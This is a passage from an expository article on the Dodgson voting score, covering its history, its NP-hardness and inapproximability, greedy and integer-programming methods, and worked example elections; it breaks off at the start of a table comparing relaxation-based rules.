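# Greedy approximation of the Dodgson score: how close heuristics come to the minimum number of swaps, and when they fail

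## What is the Dodgson score?

The Dodgson score measures how far a candidate is from beating every rival in head-to-head majority votes. It is the smallest total number of swaps that would make the candidate do so, where a swap exchanges two candidates who are next to each other on one voter's ballot. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate with the lowest score. The score is named after Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll and who counted changes of this kind in an 1876 pamphlet. Computing it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm finds it quickly in every election, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Researchers have therefore looked for fast methods that come close. Many of these are greedy, meaning that they build an answer one step at a time and always take the step that looks best at that moment.

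### Majority cycles

An election has m candidates and n voters. Each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties, and the full list of rankings is the profile. One candidate beats another if a strict majority of voters ranks the first above the second. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate, though the majority may consist of different voters for each rival. An election has at most one Condorcet winner, since two of them would have to beat each other.

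It may also have none. McCabe-Dansted (2006), in *Approximability and Computational Feasibility of Dodgson's Rule*, gives the standard example, with three voters and three candidates:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | b |
| b | a | c |
| c | b | a |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 3 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. McCabe-Dansted also gives a version in which three soldiers march in a line and each wants to be as near the rear as possible. Whatever the order, two of the three would gain by sending the rear soldier to the front.

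Many voting rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and differ only when there is none. Dodgson's rule then picks the candidate who comes closest to being one. In the cycle above, a already beats b and trails c by one vote. If voter 2 swaps c and a, the ballot becomes a, c, b, and a beats both rivals. This takes one swap, so a's score is 1. By the same reasoning, b and c also score 1. All three are Dodgson winners, so choosing one requires a tie-break.

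### What Dodgson proposed in 1876

Dodgson wrote three pamphlets on voting between 1873 and 1876 for his colleagues at Christ Church, who had to elect fellows and, at one point, choose a belfry. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, is sure that Dodgson began this work without knowing that Condorcet had described such cycles in 1785, or that Condorcet's contemporary Borda had also written about elections. The college library's copy of the volume containing Borda's paper has never had its pages cut.

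The third pamphlet, *A method of taking votes*, contains the score. If one candidate beats every other, the meeting considers a formal motion to elect that candidate. If the majorities are "cyclical", the members debate further and may strike out anyone who loses to every member of the cycle. The chairman then tells them how many changes of votes each remaining candidate would need to beat all the others, and members can revise their ballots. If nobody will make any further change and the cycle remains, the result is "no Election".

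So Dodgson meant the number to inform a debate, and no candidate wins by having the lowest one. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, concluded that Dodgson never proposed the rule that carries his name and only used it implicitly to criticise other rules. The pamphlet's examples support this conclusion. In one, fifteen electors rank four candidates, and Dodgson reports that candidate a needs six changes, b five, c two and d one. A procedure that repeatedly strikes out the candidate with the fewest votes removes d first, but Dodgson writes, "It seems clear that d ought to win".

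Green-Armytage's *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis* (2023) credits the theorist Peter Fishburn, who wrote of "Dodgson's function" in 1973, with turning the score into a voting rule, and calls the rule's modern name misleading. But *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, by Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, states that Dodgson himself defined the system in which the lowest score wins. That is hard to reconcile with a procedure whose last provision is to elect nobody, although Dodgson plainly treated a low count as a strong claim to the office. Fishburn was also uneasy about the name, in his case because the rule has serious defects. Brandt's *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* collects examples, including elections where tripling every ballot, or moving the winner up on some ballots, changes who wins.

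"Changes of votes" could mean swaps of neighbouring candidates on a ballot, or reversals of voters' head-to-head preferences. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) treats the second count as a separate rule, Simplified Dodgson, under which an altered ballot need not remain a consistent ranking. Dodgson gave figures for four elections, but the two counts agree for every candidate in all four, so his figures don't show which he meant. When a single change was enough, however, he showed it as a swap of two neighbours. Later writers settled on swaps, and *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) defines the score as the smallest number of adjacent swaps that makes a candidate the Condorcet winner.

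### Deficits and pushes

Call the candidate whose score is wanted a*. A strict majority of n voters is 1 + ⌊n/2⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down: two voters out of three, three out of four, three out of five. The deficit of a* against a rival r is the number of further ballots on which a* must overtake r in order to beat r. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2012), in *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, write it as

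deficit against r = max(0, 1 + ⌊n/2⌋ − number of voters who rank a* above r).

If four voters prefer r and one prefers a*, the deficit is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. A rival with a positive deficit is called live, and a* already beats all the others. The deficit can be smaller than the margin of defeat because each ballot that changes sides removes a vote from the rival and adds one to a*. *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners* gives an example in which a candidate trails a rival by twenty votes and eleven voters changing sides are enough to reverse the result.

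When a live rival stands directly above a* on some ballot, one swap lowers the deficit by one. Often other candidates stand between them, and a* must pass those first. A push moves a* up a single ballot by one or more places and takes one swap per place, whether or not the candidates it passes are live.

The definition also allows swaps that don't move a* up, such as swapping two rivals or moving a* down. Covey and Homan (2008), in *Efficient, deterministic voting rules that approximate Dodgson and Young scores*, proved that the minimum number of swaps can always be achieved using only swaps that move a* up.

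To see why, take any solution with the fewest swaps and consider one ballot. If a* has passed nobody there, we can drop all the swaps on that ballot. Otherwise, let r be the rival who originally stood highest among those a* has passed, k places above a*. Because a* is now above r, each of the k − 1 candidates originally between them must have changed order with r or with a*. Together with the pair of r and a*, that makes at least k reversed pairs. Each swap reverses one pair, so the ballot took at least k swaps. Moving a* straight up k places takes exactly k swaps and passes r and everyone in between, which leaves a* at least as well off against every rival. Replacing the swaps on each ballot in this way cannot raise the total.

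A solution is therefore a list of n whole numbers, one push length for each ballot. McCabe-Dansted (2010) points out in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* that the order of the candidates below a* also stops mattering, since a* never moves down among them.

The argument depends on every ballot ranking all the candidates. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2018), in *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, consider voters who only sort candidates into approved and disapproved, where each move shifts one candidate from one group to the other. If a voter approves of a and disapproves of c, moving c up is not enough for c to overtake a on that ballot, because a must also move down.

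### Papers that ask only for a tie

Some definitions require only that the candidate beat or tie each rival. With an odd number of voters, the scores are the same as under the usual definition, because two candidates cannot tie when every voter gives a strict ranking. With an even number, the scores can be lower. Suppose two voters both rank a above b above c. Under the usual definition, c must overtake both rivals on both ballots and scores 4, while b scores 2. If a tie is enough, c scores 2 and b scores 1.

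McCabe-Dansted's 2010 paper uses the tie version and bounds the difference between the two scores. Turning ties into wins requires a candidate to overtake each of the m − 1 rivals on at most one more ballot, and each overtaking takes at most m − 1 swaps, so the scores differ by at most (m − 1)². This bound depends only on the number of candidates, so the difference matters less as the electorate and the scores grow, though it can still change the winner in a small election.

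### An election with three ballots

Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues illustrate their greedy algorithm with a small election that has three voters and eleven candidates (a*, b, c and d1 to d8). Here are the ballots from the top down to a*, with the number of places a* would have to move up to pass b or c.

| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* | Push to pass b | Push to pass c |
|---|---|---|---|
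| 1 | b, d1, d2, c, d3, a* | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | b, d4, d5, a* | 3 | already ahead |
| 3 | c, b, d6, d7, d8, a* | 4 | 5 |

A majority is two voters. Nobody ranks a* above b, so the deficit against b is 2. One voter ranks a* above c, so the deficit against c is 1. Each of d1 to d8 ranks above a* on only one ballot, so a* already beats all eight and still has to beat only b and c.

The score can be found by hand. Since a* must pass b on two ballots, there are three pairs of ballots to try.

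- Ballots 1 and 2 cost 5 + 3 = 8, and the push on ballot 1 passes c on the way, so nothing more is needed.
- Ballots 2 and 3 cost 3 + 4 = 7, but a* is then still behind c on ballots 1 and 3. The cheapest repair is one more place on ballot 3, which brings the total to 8.
- Ballots 1 and 3 cost 5 + 4 = 9 before anything else.

The Dodgson score of a* is therefore 8, which can be reached in two ways, by pushing a* up 5, 3 and 0 places on the three ballots or by pushing it up 0, 3 and 5 places.

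Only three of the eight swaps reduce a deficit. In the second solution, a* passes b twice and c once, and uses the other five swaps to pass d4, d5, d6, d7 and d8. These are filler candidates, rivals whom a* already beats but who stand between a* and a live rival. Filler increases the number of swaps needed to gain a vote on some ballots. One long push can also pass several live rivals, so the best choice on one ballot depends on the choices made on the others. Every case is easy to check with three ballots, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as voters and candidates are added.

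### Measuring the error of a fast method

A fast method may return a number other than 8 for a*. Its approximation ratio on a profile is the score it returns divided by the true score, so an answer of 10 would have a ratio of 1.25. A guarantee bounds the ratio for every profile. If a method never returns too low a number, a guarantee of 2 means its answer is always between the true score and twice that score.

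A Condorcet winner has a true score of 0, so the ratio is undefined, but the bounds still apply because any multiple of 0 is 0. A method that satisfies them must return 0 for a Condorcet winner and a positive number for every other candidate, so it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, however inaccurate its other scores are.

Computing Dodgson's rule can mean finding a candidate's score, finding the winner, or ranking all the candidates by score. Knowing every exact score settles all three, but finding the winner sometimes takes much less work. In the election above, b is first on two ballots out of three and so beats everyone. That makes b the Dodgson winner with a score of 0, so there is no need to work out that a* needs eight swaps. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a whole class of elections where the winner is easier to find than a score, though under a different rule,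 Young's, which scores a candidate by the size of the largest set of voters among whom the candidate beats or ties every rival. When voters only approve or disapprove of candidates, finding Young's winner is easy, but finding a given candidate's score is NP-complete.

A method that approximates Dodgson scores closely can still rank candidates incorrectly. Suppose two candidates have true scores of 8 and 9, and a method returns 10 for the first and 9 for the second. Both estimates are within 25% of the true scores, but they put the candidates in the wrong order.

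## How hard is the score to compute, or even to approximate?

The three-ballot election allows only 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 possible lists of pushes, but an election with 25 voters and 25 candidates can allow as many as 25²⁵, or about 10³⁵.

There are proofs that no fast algorithm computes the Dodgson score in every election unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. A large number of possibilities would not be enough to show that the problem is hard, since a road map also has a vast number of routes between two towns, and a navigation program finds the shortest one almost at once.

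### Scores and winners

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a candidate's score is at most a given number k. The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given a list of at most k swaps that make the candidate beat every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because each of them can be translated into a question about a Dodgson score. They showed this by translating a problem about sets of three elements, which asks whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

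They also proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a candidate is a Dodgson winner, but left open whether that problem is in NP. To show that a candidate wins with a score of 8, we can list 8 swaps that achieve that score, but we must also show that no rival scores 7 or less, and nobody knows a short proof for that kind of claim.

In 1997, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe established the exact difficulty of the winner problem. They proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that it is complete for a class called parallel access to NP, written Θ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can send one list of NP questions to a device that instantly returns all the answers together.

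Finding the winner is in this class. No score exceeds (m − 1)n, since that many swaps would take a candidate from the bottom of every ballot to the top. We can therefore ask, for every candidate and every number up to this limit, whether the candidate's score is at most that number. In the three-ballot election this takes 11 × 30 = 330 questions, and the answers determine every score.

The class has a second definition, in which the computer asks its questions one at a time and is limited to about the logarithm of the input size. In the same election, the computer can find the lowest score between 0 and 30 by repeatedly halving the range, using five questions of the form "does any candidate score at most i?" A sixth question checks whether a* has that score.

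It is harder to prove that comparing scores is as hard as any other problem in the class. Hemaspaandra and colleagues used a lemma by Klaus Wagner about lists of NP questions in which all the "yes" answers come before all the "no" answers. The lemma says that a problem is as hard as any in the class if it can be used to tell whether the number of yeses is odd. They showed how to turn each question into an election where a chosen candidate scores k if the answer is yes and k + 1 if it is no, and how to combine several elections into one where a candidate's score is the sum of the separate scores.

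The odd-numbered questions go into one combined election and the even-numbered questions into another. If the number of yeses is even, both elections contain the same number of noes. If it is odd, the election with the even-numbered questions contains one more no. Comparing the two total scores, after adjusting for the known values of k, therefore shows whether the number of yeses is odd. A further construction merges the two elections into one in which this comparison determines who wins.

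The winner problem is therefore not NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes built on NP, collapses to NP. Most complexity theorists think it does not. In 2025, *Drawing a Map of Elections* still listed Θ₂ᵖ-completeness as the standing result. According to *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, the result also holds when a candidate need only tie with each rival, not beat them, and when the question is whether a candidate is the only winner.

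A fast approximate method could exist even though a fast exact one does not, because knowing a score to within a few percent usually doesn't settle whether it is at most k. To rule out such a method, we need elections where it is hard to tell a low score from a much higher one.

### Set cover as an election

Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues built such elections from the set cover problem, where the goal is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element of a universe of N elements. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} cover everything and no single set does, so the answer is 2.

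In the election, each element becomes a live rival with a deficit of 1, and each set becomes a ballot on which a push to the top passes exactly the live rivals in that set. Choosing a set corresponds to making that push. A short block of filler candidates, Z, makes each of these pushes take roughly the same number of swaps, and a long block, F, makes passing the live rivals on any other ballot take too many swaps to be worthwhile. In this small example, the live rivals are u1 to u4, and 20 candidates in Z and 100 in F are enough.

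| Ballot | Order, from top to bottom | Fillers directly above a* |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | u1, u2, Z, a*, F, u3, u4 | 20 |
| Set 2 | u2, u3, Z, a*, F, u1, u4 | 20 |
| Set 3 | u3, u4, Z, a*, F, u1, u2 | 20 |
| Balance 1 | u1, u2, u3, u4, F, a*, Z | 100 |
| Balance 2 | u1, u4, F, a*, Z, u2, u3 | 100 |
| Balance 3 | u1, u2, u3, u4, F, a*, Z | 100 |
| Last | a*, then everyone else | 0 |

The balance ballots are added to give a* the required deficits. Candidate a* ranks above u2 on three of the seven ballots (set ballot 3, balance ballot 2 and the last ballot), one short of a majority. It also ranks above each of u1, u3 and u4 on three ballots. It ranks above the fillers in Z on the balance ballots and the last ballot, and above those in F on the set ballots and the last ballot. That makes four ballots in each case, so a* already beats all 120 fillers.

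The same arrangement works for any collection of sets. An element in f sets ranks above a* on f set ballots, and the construction places it below a* on exactly f − 1 balance ballots. Including the last ballot, a* ranks above the element on as many ballots as there are sets, which is always one short of a majority.

The minimum number of swaps that makes a* win is 44. Passing a live rival on a balance ballot would take more than 100 swaps, because a* would first have to pass all 100 members of F. Among the set ballots, u1 is above a* only on the first and u4 only on the third, so a* has to move up on both. It has to pass the 20 members of Z on each of these ballots and each of the four live rivals once, two per ballot, which takes 22 swaps per ballot.

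Dividing the score by the length of Z and rounding down gives the size of the smallest cover. Here, 44 divided by 20 rounds down to 2. In general, if the smallest cover has c sets, the score is at least c times the length of Z, plus N, and at most c times the length of Z, plus cN. Since c is never more than N, the division gives exactly c if Z has more than N² candidates and F is longer than Z. The election can still be written down in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for the Dodgson score would also solve set cover, which is NP-complete. The number of ballots is odd, so the argument also holds under the definition in papers that require only a tie.

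### A limit on every fast approximation

Set cover is also hard to approximate, and the same election construction shows that the Dodgson score is too. Raz and Safra showed in 1997 that, for some constant α greater than 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish set cover problems where K sets are enough from those where every cover needs at least αK ln N sets. Feige showed in 1998 that α can be as close to 1 as we like, though under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

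Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues give Z a length of ζN, where ζ is a large constant, and F a length of αζKN ln N, rounded up. The two kinds of problem then lead to very different scores:

- If K sets are enough, a* can go to the top of the K matching ballots. Each push takes at most ζN + N swaps, so the score is at most (1 + ζ)KN.
- If every cover needs at least αK ln N sets, a* must either pass Z on that many ballots or pass F at least once. Either way, the score is at least αζKN ln N.

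The higher score is at least αζ/(1 + ζ) × ln N times the lower one. With ζ = 99 this is 0.99α ln N, and larger values of ζ bring it as close to α ln N as we like. If a fast method guaranteed a smaller approximation ratio than this, we could use its answers to tell which kind of set cover problem the election came from, which Raz, Safra and Feige proved is hard to do. The argument applies to any fast method, including greedy algorithms and linear programming.

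A statement about voting should give the bound in terms of the number of candidates m instead of the number of elements N. Almost all the candidates are in F, and K is at most N, so m is at most about a constant times N² ln N. Then ln m is at most 2 ln N plus much smaller terms, so ln N is at least about ½ ln m. With Feige's value of α, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio of (½ − ε) ln m for any ε > 0.

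The sequential greedy algorithm guarantees a ratio of H_(m−1), or roughly ln m. This is the best known guarantee, and it is about twice the lower bound of ½ ln m. Later work does not appear to have raised that bound. The factor of ½ comes entirely from the length of F, and a construction that needed fewer fillers would give a higher bound, so there is no strong reason to think ½ ln m is the true limit.

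An earlier construction, published by McCabe-Dansted in 2006, shows how much the fillers matter. It translates the minimum dominating set problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network such that every other point is directly connected to one of them, into a Dodgson election. For a network of k points, the election has 2k + 1 voters, and dividing the score by k² and rounding down gives the size of the smallest dominating set.

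The design is similar, but each of the k balance ballots has its own block of 2k³ fillers, so the number of candidates m is on the order of k⁴. This makes ln k only about a quarter of ln m, so Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues calculate a lower bound of (¼ − ε) ln m. They doubled this bound by using the same block F on every balance ballot.

McCabe-Dansted also ruled out a guarantee that the error never exceeds a fixed number of swaps. Suppose a fast method were always within 10 swaps of the true score. Replacing each of a*'s rivals in the three-ballot election with 50 copies, placed next to each other on every ballot, turns each place a* had to climb into 50 places, so the score rises from 8 to 400. The method would return a number between 390 and 410, and dividing by 50 and rounding gives exactly 8. A constant error bound would therefore give a fast exact algorithm, which cannot exist unless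 P = NP.

The Young score is even harder to approximate than the Dodgson score, for which the lower bound on the ratio is logarithmic. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues also proved that if a candidate must strictly beat every rival, it is NP-hard even to tell a Young score of 0 from a positive one, so no fast method can guarantee any approximation ratio.

The floor for Dodgson scores applies to worst-case elections, and the ones in the proof are very artificial. They contain a block of filler candidates who outnumber all the others combined and are ranked directly above a* on almost half of the ballots. A method subject to this floor could still be nearly exact on ordinary ballots.

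### Which assumption the floor needs

Feige's result assumes that some problems in NP have no algorithm running in time k^(O(log log k)), where k is the size of the input. This running time is only slightly worse than polynomial, since the exponent grows without limit but so slowly that ln ln k is about 3 when k is a billion. Most researchers believe the assumption, but it is stronger than P ≠ NP and could be false even if P and NP differ. Under P ≠ NP alone, Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues could use only Raz and Safra's result, which gives a floor of β ln m for an unspecified positive constant β.

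Dinur and Steurer (2013) later proved, in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln N is NP-hard for every ε greater than 0. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), Moshkovitz had already derived the same bound from an unproved conjecture about a problem called label cover, and Dinur and Steurer proved a weaker version of the conjecture that was still strong enough for the argument.

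Their theorem can replace Feige's in the voting proof, which uses Feige's theorem only to separate covers of K sets from covers of about K ln N sets. The rest of the construction takes polynomial time. The right value of K may be unknown, but there are only N values to try. The floor of (½ − ε) ln m therefore holds assuming only that P ≠ NP. This is a short inference from the two results, and *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule* still states the floor with Feige's assumption.

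### Elections where the exact score is easy

The hard elections above have many candidates, many voters and high scores. Exact computation can become practical when one of these quantities is small, though the three cases differ a good deal.

The score can be computed in polynomial time when the number of candidates, m, is fixed. There are only m! possible rankings, however many people vote, and voters with the same ranking are interchangeable. It is therefore enough to decide, for each ranking, on how many ballots to move the candidate up one place, two places, and so on. This is an integer program whose number of variables depends only on m, and Lenstra proved that such programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed.

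McCabe-Dansted calculated that, for a fixed number of candidates, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters. But the bound also includes a factor that depends on the number of candidates, about 10⁴ for three and 10³² for four. At a billion steps a second, 10³² steps would take far longer than the age of the universe. In practice, integer programming software runs much faster than this worst-case bound suggests.

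**Few voters.** For any fixed number of voters n, we can try every list of pushes. There are at most mⁿ lists, which is polynomial in m, but n is in the exponent, so the method soon becomes impractical as n grows. An algorithm would be much better if n affected only a separate factor of its running time, as m does in the bound for few candidates.

*Determining the Winner of a Dodgson Election is Hard* (Fellows, Jansen and colleagues, 2009) showed that this is unlikely. The proof starts from the problem of finding k points, one of each colour and all connected to each other, in a network whose points have k colours. It turns the network into an election with 2k(k + 1) ballots, so five colours always give 60 ballots, however large the network. The better kind of algorithm would therefore find these groups of points faster than most researchers think possible.

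**A low score.** Betzler and colleagues found an algorithm that decides whether a score is at most k in time O(2ᵏ · nk + nm). It goes through the ballots one at a time and records the fewest swaps needed to achieve each possible combination of gains so far. In the three-ballot election, a* needs two gains against b and one against c. The table below shows the fewest swaps that achieve at least the gains in each column, using only the ballots considered so far.

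| Ballots considered | None | b once | b twice | c once | b once, c once | b twice, c once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | – | 2 | 5 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Each row is computed from only the row above it. For example, the last entry in the bottom row is the smallest of three totals. If a* does not move on ballot 3, the total stays at 8 swaps. If a* moves up four places, it passes b, and the remaining gains of one each against b and c take 5 swaps on the first two ballots, for a total of 9. If a* moves up five places, it passes both b and c, and the one remaining gain against b takes 3 swaps, for a total of 8. The Dodgson score of a* is therefore 8.

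The factor 2ᵏ in the running time bounds the number of columns. A deficit of d allows d + 1 amounts of gain, from 0 to d, and d + 1 is at most 2ᵈ. Each swap reduces the total deficit by at most one, so if the total exceeds k, the answer is immediately no. Otherwise, multiplying the bounds 2ᵈ for all the deficits gives at most 2ᵏ columns.

The bound can be far higher than the number of columns needed. Two live rivals with deficits of 50 each need only 51 × 51 = 2,601 columns, although the score must be at least 100. With 100 live rivals and a deficit of 1 against each, the method does need 2¹⁰⁰ columns. It therefore suits elections where a* trails only a few rivals, even by large margins.

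It would also help to shrink an election before solving it, without changing whether the score is at most k. Fellows and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time procedure can always reduce an election to an equivalent one whose size is polynomial in k, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Their proof also starts from set cover, but it puts a single strong rival at the top of every set ballot to control how many sets a candidate can choose.

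**Single-peaked ballots.** The hard cases sometimes disappear when ballots are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates can be placed along one line so that, on every ballot, support falls as one moves away from the voter's favourite. For example, people choosing a room temperature might each have a favourite and like other options less the further they are from it in either direction. Brandt and colleagues showed that the Dodgson winner is easy to find for such ballots. Calculating a given candidate's score looked harder, because swaps can leave ballots that are no longer single-peaked.

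Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra also showed that on single-peaked ballots, the score is the sum of the deficits. In their example, there are 101 voters, and the candidates lie along the line in the order a1, a2, a3, a4, p. Candidate p wins only if at most 50 voters prefer any given rival to p.

| Voters | Candidates ranked above p |
|---|---|
| 10 | a1, a2, a3, a4 |
| 50 | a2, a3, a4 |
| 10 | a3, a4 |
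| 20 | a4 |
| 11 | none |

Ten voters prefer a1 to p, 60 prefer a2, 70 prefer a3 and 90 prefer a4. The deficits are 0, 10, 20 and 40, which add up to 70. Moving p to the top of 10 of the 50 ballots in the second row takes 30 swaps, and moving it to the top of all the ballots in the third and fourth rows takes 20 swaps per row, so the total is also 70.

No swap is wasted because of the way the candidates line up. Any voter who prefers a distant rival to p also prefers every rival between them to p, so the nearer rivals have deficits at least as large. If p has to pass a distant rival, it has to pass the nearer ones anyway. Rivals on the other side of p don't interfere, since no ballot ranks rivals from both sides above p.

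Other kinds of order among the voters do not always help in this way. Ballots are single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line so that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second on the other. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed that the Dodgson winner is easy to find for these ballots too, but left open how hard the score is to compute.

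Their example has four voters. Two rank the candidates a, b, p, c, and two rank them a, c, p, b. Candidate p needs three more ballots against a, one against b and one against c, for a total deficit of 5. But to pass a on three ballots, p must also pass b or c on each of them, so it passes one of the two once more than necessary, and the Dodgson score is 6.

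## How is the exact score found by integer programming?

No known algorithm computes Dodgson scores quickly for every election, but exact scores can still be computed for many elections with dozens of candidates and voters. The usual method is to solve an integer program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, with variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve such programs, so the only task specific to voting is to write the score in this form.

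### One variable for each push

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave the first integer program for the Dodgson score in 1989. Caragiannis and colleagues use a version with a variable x(i,k) for each ballot i and each push length k. The variable is 1 if a* moves up exactly k places on ballot i, and 0 otherwise. The program has four lines:

- Minimise the sum of k · x(i,k) over all ballots and push lengths.
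- For each rival r, the sum of x(i,k) over all pushes that pass r is at least the deficit against r.
- For each ballot i, the sum of x(i,k) over all push lengths is at most 1.
- Every x(i,k) is 0 or 1.

The first line is the total number of swaps, since a push of k places takes k swaps. The second counts the ballots on which a* overtakes r and requires enough of them to beat r. The third allows only one push per ballot. Without it, pushes of four and five places on ballot 3 of the three-ballot election would count as passing b twice, although b appears on that ballot only once.

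Each ballot needs a separate variable for each number of places a* could move, because gains are not proportional to the places moved. On ballot 3, a* passes only fillers in the first three places, then b in the fourth and c in the fifth. Linear inequalities cannot express this with a single variable per ballot that gives the number of places moved.

The three-ballot election has 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 variables. Eight of them stand for pushes that end by passing a filler, and a shorter push would gain just as much, so we can drop them. The remaining program is to minimise

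2x(1,2) + 5x(1,5) + 3x(2,3) + 4x(3,4) + 5x(3,5)

subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Beat b | x(1,5) + x(2,3) + x(3,4) + x(3,5) ≥ 2 |
| Beat c | x(1,2) + x(1,5) + x(3,5) ≥ 1 |
| One push on ballot 1 | x(1,2) + x(1,5) ≤ 1 |
| One push on ballot 2 | x(2,3) ≤ 1 |
| One push on ballot 3 | x(3,4) + x(3,5) ≤ 1 |

Setting x(1,5) and x(2,3) to 1 and the rest to 0 satisfies every constraint and takes 8 swaps.

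### Grouping ballots

With five candidates and 100 million voters, this program could have 400 million variables. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick grouped identical ballots, so that the size of the program depends only on the number of candidates. With m candidates, there are m! possible rankings and at most m push lengths for each, counting zero, so the program has at most m!·m variables, or 600 when m = 5.

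McCabe-Dansted reduced this further. The order of the candidates below a* is irrelevant, so ballots that differ only there can share a group. Ballots can also become equivalent as a* moves up. Suppose one ballot reads a, b, a* and another reads a, c, a*. After one swap on each, both have only a above a*, so it no longer matters which ballot we make the next swap on.

The improved program therefore has one variable for each sequence of rivals that can stand at the top of a ballot, above a*. The variable gives the number of ballots that still begin with that sequence after all the pushes. A ballot that reads a, b, c, a* counts towards three sequences: a, ab and abc. One swap removes abc, a second removes ab, and a third removes a. Each swap lowers the total count by one, so the score is the difference between the total at the start and the largest total that can remain.

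The integer program has three kinds of constraint. A sequence cannot remain on more ballots than it started on. It must remain on at least as many ballots as all the sequences that extend it by one candidate combined, because a ballot that begins with abc also begins with ab. For each rival r, the sequences ending in r can together remain on at most half of the ballots, rounded down.

With five candidates, the four rivals form 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences of one to four candidates. In general, m candidates give fewer than (m − 1)!·e sequences, where e is about 2.718. For m = 5 this bound is 65.2, about a ninth of the earlier 600.

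The bound is useful when voters greatly outnumber candidates. With 25 candidates, it is about 10²⁴ variables, but an election with five voters needs at most 24 × 5 = 120, because the program can omit sequences that appear on no ballot.

### Fractions give a lower bound

If the variables may take any value between 0 and 1, the integer program becomes a linear program, called the linear relaxation, which is solvable in polynomial time. Setting x(1,5) to ½, for example, means moving a* up five places on half of voter 1's ballot. Every whole-number solution is still allowed, so the relaxation's minimum cannot be higher than the Dodgson score, but it may be lower.

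In the three-ballot election, the relaxation also has a minimum of 8. To prove this, we can put a price on each gain: 4 for passing b on a ballot and 1 for passing c. We also give ballot 2 an allowance of 1 and the other ballots none. No push then passes rivals worth more than its length plus the allowance on its ballot:

| Push | Value of live rivals passed | Length plus allowance |
|---|---|---|
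| Ballot 1, two places | 1 | 2 |
| Ballot 1, five places | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Ballot 2, three places | 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Ballot 3, four places | 4 | 4 |
| Ballot 3, five places | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |

To win, a* needs two gains against b and one against c, worth 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 in total. The allowance can cover at most 1, because ballot 2 permits at most one push, so the swaps must cover at least 8. There is therefore no solution with seven or fewer swaps, even if fractions are allowed. Checking this by trial would mean rejecting all 92 lists of pushes that total seven places or fewer.

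These prices and allowances solve a second linear program, the dual. In the notation of Caragiannis and colleagues, they are y_b = 4, y_c = 1 and z₂ = 1, with z₁ = z₃ = 0. The dual maximises the sum of each deficit times its price, minus the allowances, subject to an inequality for each push, like those in the table. A linear program's minimum always equals the maximum of its dual.

Every election therefore has a short proof of its relaxed minimum. That does not give a short proof of every Dodgson score, because the relaxed minimum can be lower. Here is a small example, in which u, v and w are rivals and h1, h2 and h3 are fillers:

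| Ballot | Order, from the top down to a* |
|---|---|
| 1 | u, v, h1, a* |
| 2 | w, u, h2, a* |
| 3 | v, w, h3, a* |

Candidate a* has a deficit of 1 against each of u, v and w. With whole pushes, a* can pass two of them on one ballot with three swaps, but needs at least two more swaps on another ballot to pass the third, so the score is 5. If fractions are allowed, a* can make half of the three-swap push to the top on each of three ballots, for a total of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 swaps. Each rival stands above a* on two of these ballots, so the two halves add up to the one gain that a* needs. A dual value of 1.5 for each rival proves that 4.5 is the fractional minimum.

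The difference grows with the number of fillers. With 100 fillers on each ballot instead of one, the score is 203 and the relaxed minimum is 153.

McCabe-Dansted found an election with six candidates and five voters where the score is 5 and the fractional solution is 4.5, and conjectured that the two values always agree if there are fewer than six candidates or fewer than five voters. The election above has seven candidates and three voters, so the part of the conjecture about voters is false.

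### Three voting rules based on the relaxation

The relaxed minimum can also be used as a score. McCabe-Dansted compares three rules that use it, each electing the candidate with the lowest score. All three require a* only to tie with each rival, so it must gain votes equal to half its margin of defeat. They differ in how they round. In the three-ballot election, a* loses to b by 3 votes and to c by 1.

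| Rule | Gains needed against b and c | Score of a* |
|---|---|---|
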